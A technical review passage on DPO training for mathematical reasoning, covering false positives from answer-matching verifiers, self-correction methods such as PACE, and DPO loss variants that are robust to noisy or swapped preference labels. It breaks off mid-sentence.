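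A developer does not know p for each problem, but the number of attempts before the first acceptance is evidence about it. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) treat every value of p as equally likely beforehand and update on the observed attempts. They prove that the expected probability of a false positive rises with N, the attempt on which the verifier first accepts a solution. They give this probability as an integral, which works out to Nf / (1 + Nf). With f = 5%, it is 9% for a first acceptance on the second attempt, 17% on the fourth, 29% on the eighth and 44% on the sixteenth.

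A larger sampling budget raises the risk of false positives by adding problems for which solutions are rarely accepted. For any given problem, the sixteenth sample is as likely to be a false positive as the first. Building pairs amplifies the risk if every problem contributes one pair, because a problem with one accepted solution in 16 then counts as much as a problem with eight. A developer could therefore keep a budget of 16 and drop the problems with only one or two accepted solutions, although none of the methods that Rao and colleagues compare does this.

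The derivation assumes that f is the same for every problem, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that it is not. With a verifier that checks only final answers, f depends partly on how easy the answer is to guess. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, at least one of 16 independent random guesses will be correct less than 2% of the time. If there are only ten plausible answers, at least one will be correct 81% of the time.

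Rejected solutions, in contrast, are more likely to be mislabeled on easy problems. Suppose a verifier rejects 10% of correct solutions and every wrong one. On a problem that the policy solves half the time, about 9% of the rejected solutions are correct. On a problem that it solves 90% of the time, 47% of them are correct, and training on a pair that contains one may teach the policy to avoid a harmless way of writing the answer. Rule-based checkers wrongly reject solutions more often than they wrongly accept them, so very easy problems deserve as much suspicion as very hard ones.

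### How often a right answer rests on bad reasoning

Rao and colleagues tested the prediction on solutions by Qwen3-8B that an answer-matching verifier had accepted. They grouped problems by how many samples it took to obtain both an accepted and a rejected solution. In the later two groups, the verifier had rejected all the earlier samples. Three people with mathematics PhDs re-checked 100 accepted solutions from each group, without knowing which group a solution came from. Two language models judged 1,000 from each group.

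| Share judged to be false positives | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

These figures depend on a broad definition of a false positive. The model judges had to fail a solution if its conclusion was wrong or incomplete, or if its reasoning contained a material error, an unjustified jump or an unsupported claim that could affect the conclusion. Rao and colleagues print no separate instructions for the mathematicians, who presumably applied the same standard. Most of the failed solutions therefore probably reached the correct answer through unsound reasoning. For the formula above to give 28% at two attempts, the verifier would have to accept about one wrong solution in five, far more than rule-based answer checkers accept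 in audits.

With 100 solutions per group, the 95% intervals are roughly 20–37%, 26–45% and 39–59%. The rise from the first group to the last is clear, but the middle group's true rate could equal that of either other group. Only one person read each solution, so the test doesn't measure how often the mathematicians would have disagreed.

Other studies also find many solutions that reach the correct answer through unsound reasoning, though they define unsound reasoning differently. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read solutions by Llama and Qwen models step by step, ignoring minor errors that did not affect the answer. In one solution to a competition problem, Llama-3.1-70B said it would derive a formula, simplify it and compute a ratio, but gave the right answer, 245, without doing any of these.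 Wang and colleagues found that the share of such solutions rose with the difficulty of the problems. The share was also higher when they counted a problem as solved if any of N samples had the right answer than when a reward model picked one sample. Building preference pairs resembles the first case because it searches the samples for any that the verifier accepts.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, measured the effect at very large sampling budgets. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with rewards for final answers only, then sampled 1,024 solutions to each problem from AIME 2024. The policy reached the correct final answer at least once on about 58% of the problems, but it did so with valid reasoning on 26.7%. More than half of the problems with a correct final answer therefore had no valid solution among the 1,024 samples.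 The score that required valid reasoning also levelled off at around 64 samples, while the score based on final answers kept rising.

Many of these answers may come from memory. Mang and colleagues prompted the policy for an answer with no reasoning and collected its 64 most likely replies. The right answer was among them for 83% of problems on which a solution had stated the right result without deriving it, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of unsound solution. A policy that was trained on a problem and its answer earlier can produce that answer with bad reasoning, and more sampling gives it more chances to do so.

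*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (Deng, 2026) reports a similar result with an even larger sample. With 2,048 samples per problem, the base model Mathstral-7B reached the right answer to four AIME 2024 problems on which a trained version always failed, but none of those right answers came with a valid solution. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would get a problem right at least once in 2,048 attempts about 87% of the time.

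Stronger models also reach correct answers through unsound reasoning, though less often. Mang and colleagues collected 32 problems that their small policy had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning, and gave them to leading models of 2025. Of the correct answers, 4 of GPT-5's 29 and 12 of o4-mini's 25 relied on unsound reasoning. These rates are not typical, because the problems were selected for being easy to answer correctly with unsound reasoning.

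### Which right solution to choose

Pang and colleagues cycled through all the accepted solutions, and Xiong and colleagues picked one at random. Both methods treat every accepted solution as equally good. Xiong and colleagues had noticed their policy giving memorised answers after faulty reasoning, so they first removed accepted solutions in which the last piece of code returned an error but the policy still gave the right answer. This filter requires no extra work, but it detects only one sign of the problem and works only when the policy runs code.

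A language model can read the reasoning instead, but it may miss many unsound solutions. In the re-check by Rao and colleagues, the better judge rejected 24.4% of solutions in the hardest group, while the mathematicians rejected 49%. Even if all the judge's rejections were correct, it caught only about half of the unsound solutions. Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o performed poorly at this task. Newer models probably do better, and process reward models may too.

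The chosen solution can also come from a stronger model. *InfiAlign* (2025) describes pairing a verified solution from a model such as DeepSeek-R1 with one of the policy's own wrong solutions, preferably a long one. Hard problems can then supply pairs even if the policy rarely solves them. But the two solutions also differ in style and often in length, so the policy can lower the DPO loss by learning those differences rather than correctness.

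Rao and colleagues' PACE method has the policy correct its own failures. It samples only two solutions per problem. If the verifier accepts one and rejects the other, they form an ordinary pair. If it accepts both, PACE skips the problem. If it rejects both, the policy receives the problem, one of the failed attempts and the reference answer, and writes a new solution that should lead to that answer. This corrected solution becomes the chosen one, and the failed attempt to which the policy assigns the higher probability becomes the rejected one.

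A policy that already has the answer can easily write reasoning that appears to lead to it but doesn't. PACE therefore includes a consistency filter. The filter removes the final answer from the corrected solution and has the policy complete the remaining reasoning, taking the most probable token at each step. If the completion does not give the reference answer, PACE discards the solution.

The filter checks whether the reasoning leads to the answer, not whether it is valid. If a faulty step has already produced the right number, the policy will probably repeat that number. For example, one of the published corrections adds 2 and −i, writes the sum as −1 + 2i instead of 2 − i, and still gets the right absolute value, √5.

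### Does correction beat more sampling?

Rao and colleagues compared PACE with ordinary iterative DPO at four sampling budgets. Each of the four rounds used 40,000 problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with standard deviations of at most 0.8 points over three seeds.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 55.2% | 54.6% |
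| DPO, 2 samples | 21.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| DPO, 4 samples | 21.1% | 57.5% | 56.5% |
| DPO, 8 samples | 20.6% | 57.3% | 56.9% |
| DPO, 16 samples | 20.7% | 57.8% | 56.9% |
| PACE | 22.2% | 57.5% | 57.6% |

PACE took a fifth to a quarter of the processing time of 16-sample DPO, which is a good reason to use it. It beat two-sample DPO by 0.5 to 0.9 points, but the accuracy gaps are too small to show that it produces better pairs. More samples seemed to hurt Llama slightly and help Qwen3-4B slightly. On the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, with extended reasoning switched off, accuracy rose steadily from 33.7% with two samples to 36.3% with 16, and PACE scored 34.1%.

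If rare successes were harming the larger runs, an equal number of pairs from those runs should train a worse model. Rao and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 pairs from each method. DPO scored 21.3% with 2 or 4 samples and 21.4% with 8 or 16, while PACE scored 21.9%. At this scale, either the extra false positives from a larger budget did no visible harm, or the benefit of harder problems offset the harm.

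The filter seems to matter, because poor corrections can be worse than none. Without it, PACE scored 21.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, below the 21.7% of two-sample DPO with no corrections. Giving the policy only the problem and the answer, without the failed attempt, lowered the score to 18.0%.

Rao and colleagues also argue that learning from rare successes requires larger changes to the policy, even with perfect labels. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies assign identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ more. To raise the success rate on a problem from 1/N to a target η, the policy must diverge from its starting point by at least about η log N, minus a term that does not depend on N. In their experiments, the divergence rose from 0.0031 with two samples to 0.0071 with 16, compared with 0.0029 for PACE. But the 16-sample run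 also trained on about three times as many pairs as either of the others, which alone could explain a larger divergence.

### A test with wrong reference answers

PACE's strongest results come from a test with deliberate label noise, in which Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the reference answers with "0" and trained Llama-3.1-8B for four rounds. The *noise hit rate* measures how often a method found a solution that matched a corrupted answer and used it. The last column is an estimate based on the published numbers of pairs.

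| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Noise hit rate | Share of pairs with a corrupted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 2 samples | 20.0% | 19.1% | 16.8% | 12.7% | 4.3% | 9% |
| DPO, 16 samples | 19.5% | 20.3% | 20.8% | 19.1% | 28.1% | 15% |
| PACE | 18.3% | 19.1% | 20.1% | 20.4% | 4.9% | 7% |

The estimate assumes that the noise hit rate is a share of the 8,000 corrupted problems in a round of 40,000. The published pair counts fit this assumption almost exactly. With 16 samples, a hit rate of 28.1% gives about 2,250 noisy pairs out of 14,823. Larger sampling budgets also find many more good pairs, so although the noise hit rates of the two DPO runs differ sixfold, the share of noisy pairs in their training data differs less than twofold.

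The noise hit rate also does not predict the damage. Two-sample DPO had the lowest rate and by far the worst outcome. Rao and colleagues attribute its collapse to a shortage of training pairs, but the noise reduced its pairs only from 4,221 to 3,722, and with clean labels the same method finished at 21.7%. Perhaps the policy gradually learned to answer "0", which would have raised its noise hit rate in later rounds. The published rates are snapshots and cannot confirm this.

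PACE finished 1.3 points ahead of 16-sample DPO and was still improving. But the 16-sample run had reached 20.8% in the third round, higher than PACE reached in any round. A developer who checked each round on a small set of clean problems and kept the best policy would therefore have seen little difference between the two methods. Rao and colleagues do not report how much the results of this test varied between seeds.

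The corruption also differs from most natural errors because few solutions end in "0" by accident. Two samples therefore rarely include a match to a corrupted answer, while 16 do so much more often. Real mistakes in a dataset can coincide with mistakes the policy often makes. If the reference answer for Natalia's clips were 24, which three of the eight solutions gave, two samples would produce a bad pair 47% of the time and 16 samples almost always. Drawing few samples would then offer much less protection. The correction step would also write towards a plausible wrong answer, which the consistency filter would be less likely to catch than "0".

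The test provides little evidence about unsound solutions that reach the correct answer either, although the human re-check was mainly about these. A policy that matches a corrupted "0" gets the answer wrong, so it is a different kind of error. Rao and colleagues did not measure whether PACE reduces the number of unsound solutions the trained policy produces.

### Which wrong solution to reject

A useful rejected solution is a mistake the policy tends to make. If the solution is already very improbable, lowering its probability further does little to change what the policy writes. When Rao and colleagues replaced PACE's rejected solutions with random ones, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 22.2% to 19.8%. Nikazad and Ramanujan likewise preferred real failed attempts to artificial ones such as generic error messages, and gave pairs with real attempts 20% more weight.

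A close match between the two solutions also helps isolate the mistake. In PACE's pairs, the corrected solution and the failed attempt had an average similarity of about 0.95, on a scale where 1 means a text-comparison model finds no difference. But closeness makes labelling errors more harmful. If two solutions differ only in the notation for the same answer and the verifier rejects one, training on the pair can only instill a preference for notation. Developers can avoid many such pairs by running the second check on rejected answers before building pairs.

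Even a genuinely wrong solution usually starts with correct steps, and plain DPO, like GRPO, penalises those steps along with the mistake. *MDPO* (Lin, 2025) addresses this by building some pairs in which both solutions share the problem and all the steps before the likely mistake. To find that mistake, the method cuts a wrong solution off after each step and has a model complete it several times. If the share of wrong completions rises after a particular step, the method treats that step as the likely mistake. For arithmetic mistakes, GPT-4 finds and corrects the first faulty calculation.

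Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 54.2% on MATH before training, 54.6% after plain DPO and 56.5% after Lin's method. Lin also changed the loss, which may explain part of the gain, although an established version of that loss reached only 54.9% with whole solutions. The method still labels completions by their final answers, so a completion that reaches the right answer by chance can make a bad step look sound.

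A developer may not need many pairs. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) describes selecting pairs by the gap in reasoning quality between the chosen and rejected solutions. On hard mathematics problems, training on subsets of 5,000 pairs came within 0.65 points of the 60% accuracy from the full set. The gap in step coherence, roughly how well each step follows from the one before, was the most consistent guide for selection. With a few thousand pairs instead of tens of thousands, it is feasible to have a strong model, or even people, read the chosen solutions before training.

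## Choosing a DPO loss for data with wrong labels

Careful pair selection still leaves some wrong labels, and the loss determines how much harm they do. Plain DPO handles them badly because it gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks opposite to their labels. The many proposed alternatives include cDPO, rDPO, ROPO, PerpCorrect, FA-DPO and PLC-DPO. The main noise tests of all six used chat replies or summaries with deliberately swapped labels, not mathematical solutions with wrong correctness labels. Their results may not carry over to mathematics, where label errors have a different structure.

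### What a swapped pair does to the gradient

The DPO loss depends only on the *margin* m, which is the implicit reward of the chosen solution minus that of the rejected one. The loss is −log σ(m), and its slope is −σ(−m). A negative slope means training increases the margin.

Suppose the policy already ranks a sound solution above an unsound one with a margin of 1. If the labels are correct, the slope of the loss is −σ(−1), or −0.27. If the labels are swapped, the labelled margin is −1 and the slope is −0.73. The swapped pair therefore pushes the margin 2.7 times as strongly as the correct one, in the wrong direction. At a margin of m this ratio is eᵐ, so at a margin of 3 one swapped pair cancels about twenty correct ones.

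If 20% of similar pairs are swapped, there are four correct pairs for every swapped one. The correct pairs push the margin m up and the swapped pairs push it down, and the two effects balance when eᵐ = 4, so m = ln 4, or about 1.39. The policy then assigns a probability of 80% to the correct order, even if there is no doubt about that order. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that the optimum of DPO shifts in proportion to the flip rate.

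The balance holds only while the policy treats the pairs alike. With enough training, it can memorise each pair, including the swapped ones. Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on pairs of summaries, with the preference labels swapped in 20% of them, and had GPT-4 compare the policy's summaries with the dataset's preferred ones. The policy won 56.8% of comparisons after one pass through the data and 48.6% after three.

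Most robust losses are designed for swapped pairs, in which the chosen solution is wrong and the rejected one is right. In mathematics, a swap requires two labeling errors. A wrong reference answer can cause both, as in the cookie problem whose listed answer was 2 instead of 14. A faulty comparison with the reference answer usually causes only one, which leaves two wrong solutions or two right ones, in effect a tie. Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of wrong solutions and rejects 10% of right ones, and half of the policy's solutions are right. If the errors are independent, about 14% of the pairs are ties and only 0.5% are swapped.

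### Correcting for a known flip rate

Two corrections use a single flip rate ε for the whole dataset. Conservative DPO (cDPO) is a form of label smoothing, which replaces a certain label with a probability. Robust DPO (rDPO) tries to cancel the average effect of the flips. Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, give both formulas. With ℓ(m) = −log σ(m), they are

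$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The term ℓ(−m) is the loss the pair would have with its labels swapped. cDPO adds a share of it and rDPO subtracts a share, so they move the slope in opposite directions. The slope is −(σ(−m) − ε) for cDPO and −(σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε)) for rDPO. At a margin of 1 and a flip rate of 20%, the slopes are −0.27 for DPO, −0.07 for cDPO and −0.60 for rDPO.

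The robust loss pulls more than twice as hard as DPO to compensate for the swapped pairs. If the sound solution leads by 1, a correctly labelled pair contributes −0.60 to the slope. A swapped pair has a labelled margin of −1 and a slope of −1.06, which counts as +1.06 towards the true order. With 20% of pairs swapped, the average is 0.8 × (−0.60) + 0.2 × 1.06 = −0.27, which equals the slope of DPO on clean data.

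However, the rDPO correction increases the variance of the slope by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 2.8 at a flip rate of 20% and 25 at 40%. In this example, random flips give the DPO slope a standard deviation of 0.40 and the rDPO slope one of 0.67. The correction also depends on knowing the flip rate. If the true rate is 20% but the developer assumes 10%, the average pull stops at a margin of ln 7, or 1.95, whereas on clean data it would continue.

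cDPO reduces overconfidence instead. Its slope reaches zero when σ(−m) = ε, so at a 20% flip rate it stops increasing the margin of any pair at ln 4. This limits how far the policy can memorise a swapped pair, but does not cancel the pair's effect. Averaged over actual flips, cDPO stops even earlier, at a margin of about 0.75, because the smoothing adds to the noise already in the labels. rDPO has the opposite problem when a developer trains repeatedly on a fixed dataset. At this flip rate its slope never comes closer to zero than −0.33, so it keeps increasing the margin of every pair, including swapped ones that the policy has memorised.

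The best-scoring loss varies between tests. Kong and colleagues swapped the labels on 40% of the pairs in Golden HH, a set of chat preferences, and measured how often trained versions of Llama-2-7B ranked clean test pairs correctly. Plain DPO scored 53.2%, close to guessing, while cDPO scored 65.6% and rDPO 90.5%. On the harder OASST1 dataset, with the smaller model phi-2, the order reversed, with DPO at 52.4%, cDPO at 49.2% and rDPO at 45.2%.

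rDPO also loses its guarantee if the flips follow a pattern. In tests by Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, the flips depended on features of the replies, such as their length. With 40% of Golden HH flipped this way, rDPO scored 56.8% and plain DPO 58.6%. The policy was Pythia-1B, a much smaller model than Llama-2-7B, so the size of the drop from Kong and colleagues' result is not meaningful. But a correction that assumes random errors has no reason to work on systematic ones, and answer checkers make many systematic errors.

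### Giving less weight to badly misfitted pairs

Other losses use the margin as evidence about the label. If a partly trained policy strongly favours the rejected solution, the label may be wrong. ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, adds a term to the DPO loss that limits the pull of such pairs. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

$$L_{\text{ROPO}} = \ell(m) + \alpha\,\sigma(-m)$$

with α = 14 in the main experiments. The added term levels off at α as the misfit grows, so it hardly pulls on a badly misfitted pair. Random flips also leave its optimum unchanged. At a flip rate ε below one half, its average is αε + (1 − 2ε)ασ(−m), a constant plus a scaled-down copy of the clean term. Unlike rDPO, it therefore needs no estimate of the rate.

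FA-DPO, the method of Xu and colleagues, estimates a separate flip rate ε for each pair. A small logistic regression predicts this rate from the lengths of the two replies, their log-probabilities and their implicit rewards. With p = σ(m), the loss is

$$L_{\text{FA-DPO}} = -\log\big((1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)\big)$$

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability of observing this label, allowing for the possibility that the pair was swapped. If ε is zero, the loss equals the DPO loss. If ε is one half, the label carries no information and the gradient is zero. Above one half, the gradient reverses. Training alternates between updating the regression and updating the policy.

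The table compares the slopes at four margins, with a flip rate of 20% for the losses that use one. The learning rate sets the overall scale, so only the pattern within each row matters.

| Loss | m = 3 | m = 1 | m = −1 | m = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.05 | −0.27 | −0.73 | −0.95 |
| cDPO | +0.15 | −0.07 | −0.53 | −0.75 |
| rDPO | −0.38 | −0.60 | −1.06 | −1.29 |
| ROPO | −0.17 | −0.75 | −0.87 | −0.39 |
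| FA-DPO | −0.04 | −0.18 | −0.33 | −0.12 |

DPO, cDPO and rDPO push the policy toward the label more strongly the more it prefers the response labeled worse. In ROPO and FA-DPO, this push is strongest when the policy has only a weak preference between the two responses, and it is weaker again at a reward margin of −3.

Between rounds of training, ROPO also discards the 20% of pairs with the largest loss. In one test on summaries, 60% of the pairs it discarded were swapped, compared with 34% when the losses came from plain DPO. To recover the lost prompts, it samples new replies from the policy and pairs them with the original replies, always treating the new reply as the worse one. That would be a mistake in mathematics, where the policy's new solution may be the first correct one. A developer could instead run the verifier on the new solution.

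Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on chat preferences and measured its win rate against an older OpenAI model. Swapping 40% of the preferences lowered the win rate from 90.6% to 82.7% with DPO, but only from 91.1% to 87.7% with ROPO. Their figures suggest that ROPO's new loss helped most at 40% noise, although they describe filtering as the most effective part of the method. The new loss alone raised the win rate by 3.7 points over DPO, filtering added 1.7, and the resampled replies lowered it by 0.4. On clean labels, the new loss alone did slightly worse than DPO.

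FA-DPO produced larger gains in tests by Xu and colleagues. With 40% of the pairs in the UltraFeedback chat dataset flipped, Llama-3.1-8B ranked 78.9% of clean test pairs correctly after training with FA-DPO, 66.6% with ROPO and 65.0% with DPO. This test favours FA-DPO, because a logistic model of the same kind as FA-DPO's generated the flips. Xu and colleagues made the task somewhat harder by giving the estimator only the length features. Real errors may depend on features that nobody thought to include. For a mathematics checker, answer type would be an obvious feature to add, since checkers that handle numbers well often fail on text and units.

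### Swapping the labels back

Kong and colleagues' method, PerpCorrect, repairs the dataset before the main training run. It uses *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is per token according to a model. For each pair, it subtracts the log-perplexity of the rejected reply from that of the chosen one. A high result means the model assigns the chosen reply a lower probability per token than the rejected one, which suggests that the labels were swapped.

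An untrained model cannot separate clean from swapped pairs in this way, so PerpCorrect first trains a surrogate model on about 50 pairs with verified labels. It then fits two bell curves to the perplexity differences, one for clean pairs and a mirror image for swapped ones. It takes the most clear-cut pairs at both ends, swaps the labels of those at the high end, and trains the surrogate further on all of them. After several rounds, it swaps the labels of every pair above the point where the two curves cross. The repaired data can then be used with any loss.

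In the test with 40% of Golden HH swapped, DPO on the repaired data scored 94.9%, compared with 90.5% for rDPO on the unrepaired data. On OASST1, where cDPO and rDPO had failed, DPO on the repaired data scored 68.5%. Accuracy on Golden HH rose from 81.4% with 10 verified pairs to 95.4% with 50 and 96.0% with 200. Fifty verified pairs are easy to obtain in mathematics, but perplexity may be a weaker signal there because it averages over all tokens, and a wrong solution can differ from a right one in a single digit.

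*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) corrects labels during training and allows for ties. It gives each pair three weights that sum to one, for a clean, a swapped and a tied label. It calculates them from the pair's margin, standardised using the running mean and standard deviation over recent pairs. A high standardised margin shifts weight towards "clean", a low one towards "swapped", and one near zero towards "tied". The weights combine the ordinary DPO loss, the DPO loss with the labels reversed, and a loss that pulls the margin towards zero. Training starts with plain DPO and gradually introduces the correction, which is strongest where one of the three weights dominates.

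Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO with other methods across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. A reward model scored PLC-DPO's replies above plain DPO's 60.5% of the time on average, compared with 55.5% for rDPO, the next-best method. In a test with 30% of the labels swapped, PLC-DPO won 61.9% of comparisons with a DPO policy trained on clean labels, while ROPO won 56.9% and rDPO 26.9%. That test had only 80 questions and one run per method, so the gap between PLC-DPO and ROPO could be due to chance. When Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the pairs with ties, PLC-DPO's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points.

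This last result is encouraging because faulty comparisons in mathematics produce mostly ties. But the reversed loss may be too aggressive for data with few swaps. When Cho and colleagues swapped 5% of the labels, the method still gave "swapped" 26.5% of the total weight. UltraFeedback also contains natural errors, which may explain part of this. Standardising the margin contributes too. If the average margin is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with a margin of 1 has a standardised value of −1, so the method treats it as a likely swap even though the policy ranks the pair as labelled. In a mathematics run, many below-average margins would belong to hard problems that the policy is still learning.

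Removing the reversed loss lowered PLC-DPO's average win rate in these chat tests from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the tie loss lowered it only to 57.6%. The tie loss might matter more on mathematics, but no one seems to have measured this.

### Wrong label or unlearned problem?

ROPO, FA-DPO and PLC-DPO all rely partly on the policy's own margins, which cannot distinguish a wrong label from a mistake by the policy. If the policy confidently doubles 48 in the problem about Natalia's clips, a correctly labelled pair that favours 72 has a strongly negative margin. It therefore looks like a swapped pair, even though the policy should learn from it.

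Whether it is worthwhile to give less weight to pairs with negative margins depends on how common swapped labels are. Suppose the policy ranks the better solution higher in 80% of pairs, whether or not the labels are swapped. Among 1,000 pairs with 40% swapped, 440 have negative margins, and 320 of these are swapped, so giving them less weight mostly reduces the influence of wrong labels. With 5% swapped, 230 pairs have negative margins, but 190 of these are correctly labeled pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. The chat tests mostly used flip rates of 10% to 40%, while a good rule-based checker with sound reference answers should produce far fewer swaps.

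With mathematics data, a developer can also make better use of negative margins by sending those pairs to a stronger verifier and leaving the loss unchanged. In the example with 5% swapped, the 230 pairs with negative margins contain 80% of all the swaps. Someone who reads a solution can tell a wrong reference answer from a misconception, which is impossible from the margin alone. Checking only these pairs would still miss label errors that match the policy's own mistakes, so the developer should also check a random sample of the others.

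### When the noise averages out

DPO can also do well on noisy data without correction. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) analyse when this happens. They model the internal representations of the training examples as two clusters of points on a sphere, one for each preferred reply, with some labels flipped at random. Training finds a boundary between the clusters. The random flips pull this boundary in directions that mostly cancel, so with enough examples it still ends up close to where it would be without them.

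Their theorem covers DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC. If the clusters are compact and far enough apart, the error rate on new examples stays close to zero as long as the flip rate ε satisfies

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

where N is the number of examples and γ measures how compact the clusters are. As N grows, the tolerable flip rate approaches 50%. For loosely grouped data, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), apart from logarithmic factors. Going from 10% to 40% flips therefore requires about 16 times as much data.

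Im and Li tested the theory by training Llama-3.1-8B on statements that express a particular attitude or its opposite. The average representations of the two groups of statements were 18.3 units apart for willingness to make acausal trades and 5.1 units apart for a desire to remove safety precautions. As noise increased, accuracy held up longer for the attitude with the larger separation and fell almost linearly for the other. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the groups better and was more robust to noise, while a smaller model separated them less well and was less robust.

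Mathematics probably resembles the harder case. A right and a wrong solution to the same problem can share most of their text, so a model may represent them almost identically. The theorem also applies only to short training runs, before the policy has memorised individual pairs, and to label flips that do not depend on the content. When flips do depend on content, as when a checker rejects every answer given in degrees, more data reinforces the error.

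A developer can still use the theory as a rough diagnostic by measuring how far apart the initial policy's representations of right and wrong solutions are. If the representations are close together, clean labels are worth more effort. Training for one pass instead of three requires no extra compute, and the summary results of Liang and colleagues suggest that it also limits memorisation.

### When thin data misleads the policy

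Even an honest labelling process can lead to a worse policy if the dataset contains too few examples of some kind of response. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) describe two ways this can happen in *Sail into the Headwind*, and call both reward hacking. In Type I, a poor response that appears rarely in the data is preferred by chance, so training makes it much more probable. In Type II, a good response that appears rarely is rejected by chance, so training damages a policy that was already producing it.

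Both follow from the standard model of human preferences, in which the worse response sometimes wins. It wins 27% of the time when its true reward is 1 lower. Rashidinejad and Tian construct an example with three responses, in which the best is well covered and a poor one appears only once. DPO then has a chance of about 10% or more of learning a policy whose reward is at least 0.15 below that of the best available policy, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. Adding examples of the best response or increasing β does not remove the problem.

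A mathematics verifier usually gives the same solution the same label every time, so this kind of chance matters less. But a rare line of reasoning can still reach the right answer by luck, and it may enter the dataset once as a chosen solution and never as a rejected one, which resembles Type I. A sound but unusual method that appears once, with an arithmetic slip at the end, resembles Type II.

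Rashidinejad and Tian's remedy has two parts. The first, POWER, replaces each log-ratio in the DPO loss with the response's average log-probability per token, and drops the reference model. It also adds a small term that makes the chosen response more probable. They prove that with this term POWER finds the best policy in their Type I example but still fails in their Type II example.

The second part, *dynamic labels* (the DL in POWER-DL), addresses Type II. Each pair starts with a label of 1, meaning full trust in the given order. After every step, the label moves part of the way (10% or 30% in the experiments) towards the value that would make the pair's gradient zero. For a pair labelled once, that value is the probability the policy assigns to the given order. If many similar pairs agree, the policy learns the preference before their labels have moved far. The label of a pair with no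 similar pairs soon matches what the policy already predicts, so the pair loses influence, as would a pair containing a lone correct solution to a hard problem.

Rashidinejad and Tian trained Llama-3-8B models on chat preferences and measured their accuracy on GSM8K. The scores therefore show whether chat training damages mathematical ability, not how the losses handle wrong correctness labels. The table gives the results after training on HelpSteer2, a set of about 7,000 preferences. The instruction-tuned model was instead trained on new replies to the HelpSteer2 prompts.

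| GSM8K accuracy | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 37.1% | 75.3% |
| DPO | 32.5% | 76.4% |
| DPO with an added likelihood term | 42.1% | 74.7% |
| SimPO, a variant with no reference model | 23.4% | 74.3% |
| POWER | 35.3% | 76.6% |
| POWER-DL | 36.5% | 76.3% |

POWER-DL roughly preserved the models' mathematical ability, while SimPO badly damaged that of the base model. Rashidinejad and Tian also report that POWER-DL gained up to 7 points on GSM8K with a base model trained on the larger UltraFeedback dataset. That figure is doubtful because POWER-DL's published results in this setting are identical to ROPO's on all eight benchmarks, and one set was probably copied by mistake. With the instruction-tuned model trained on UltraFeedback, POWER-DL gained 0.9 points.

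### When the chosen solution becomes less probable too

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the two solutions, so training can lower the probability of the chosen one even if every label is correct. Researchers call this effect *likelihood displacement*.

The gradients show how this happens. Let g_c be the gradient of the chosen solution's log-probability and g_r that of the rejected solution's. A small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction g_c − g_r. To a first approximation, this changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

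$$\Delta_c = g_c \cdot g_c - g_c \cdot g_r \qquad\qquad \Delta_r = g_c \cdot g_r - g_r \cdot g_r$$

The chosen log-probability's change minus the rejected one's is the squared length of g_c − g_r, so the gap between them always grows. But if the gradients point in similar directions and g_r is longer, the chosen solution becomes less probable. For example, if they point the same way with lengths 1 and 2, the chosen log-probability changes by −1 and the rejected one by −2.

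Pairs of mathematical solutions often meet both conditions. They share numbers, notation and early steps, so their gradients overlap. The rejected solution's gradient tends to be larger if that solution has more tokens or the policy assigns it a lower probability. Pairs that differ in a single step isolate the mistake well, but their similarity also makes them especially prone to this effect.

The lost probability goes to texts outside the pair, which DPO never compares. In chat, many of these texts may be acceptable replies. In mathematics, most alternatives to a correct step are wrong, and the errors accumulate over a long solution. If each token of a 100-token solution becomes 1% less probable, the whole solution becomes 63% less probable.

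The simplest remedy adds a likelihood term, −λ log π(y_c | x), to the loss, which pushes the chosen solution's probability up regardless of the rejected one. It has the best evidence on mathematics of any change to the DPO loss discussed so far. It accounted for about 11 points of Pang and colleagues' first-round gain on GSM8K. In the HelpSteer2 results above, where the chosen responses were chat replies, it raised the base model's score from 32.5% to 42.1% but lowered the instruction-tuned model's score by 1.7 points.

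*Smaug* (Pal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a more selective remedy, DPO-Positive. It subtracts a penalty from the margin if the chosen solution has become less probable than under the reference model:

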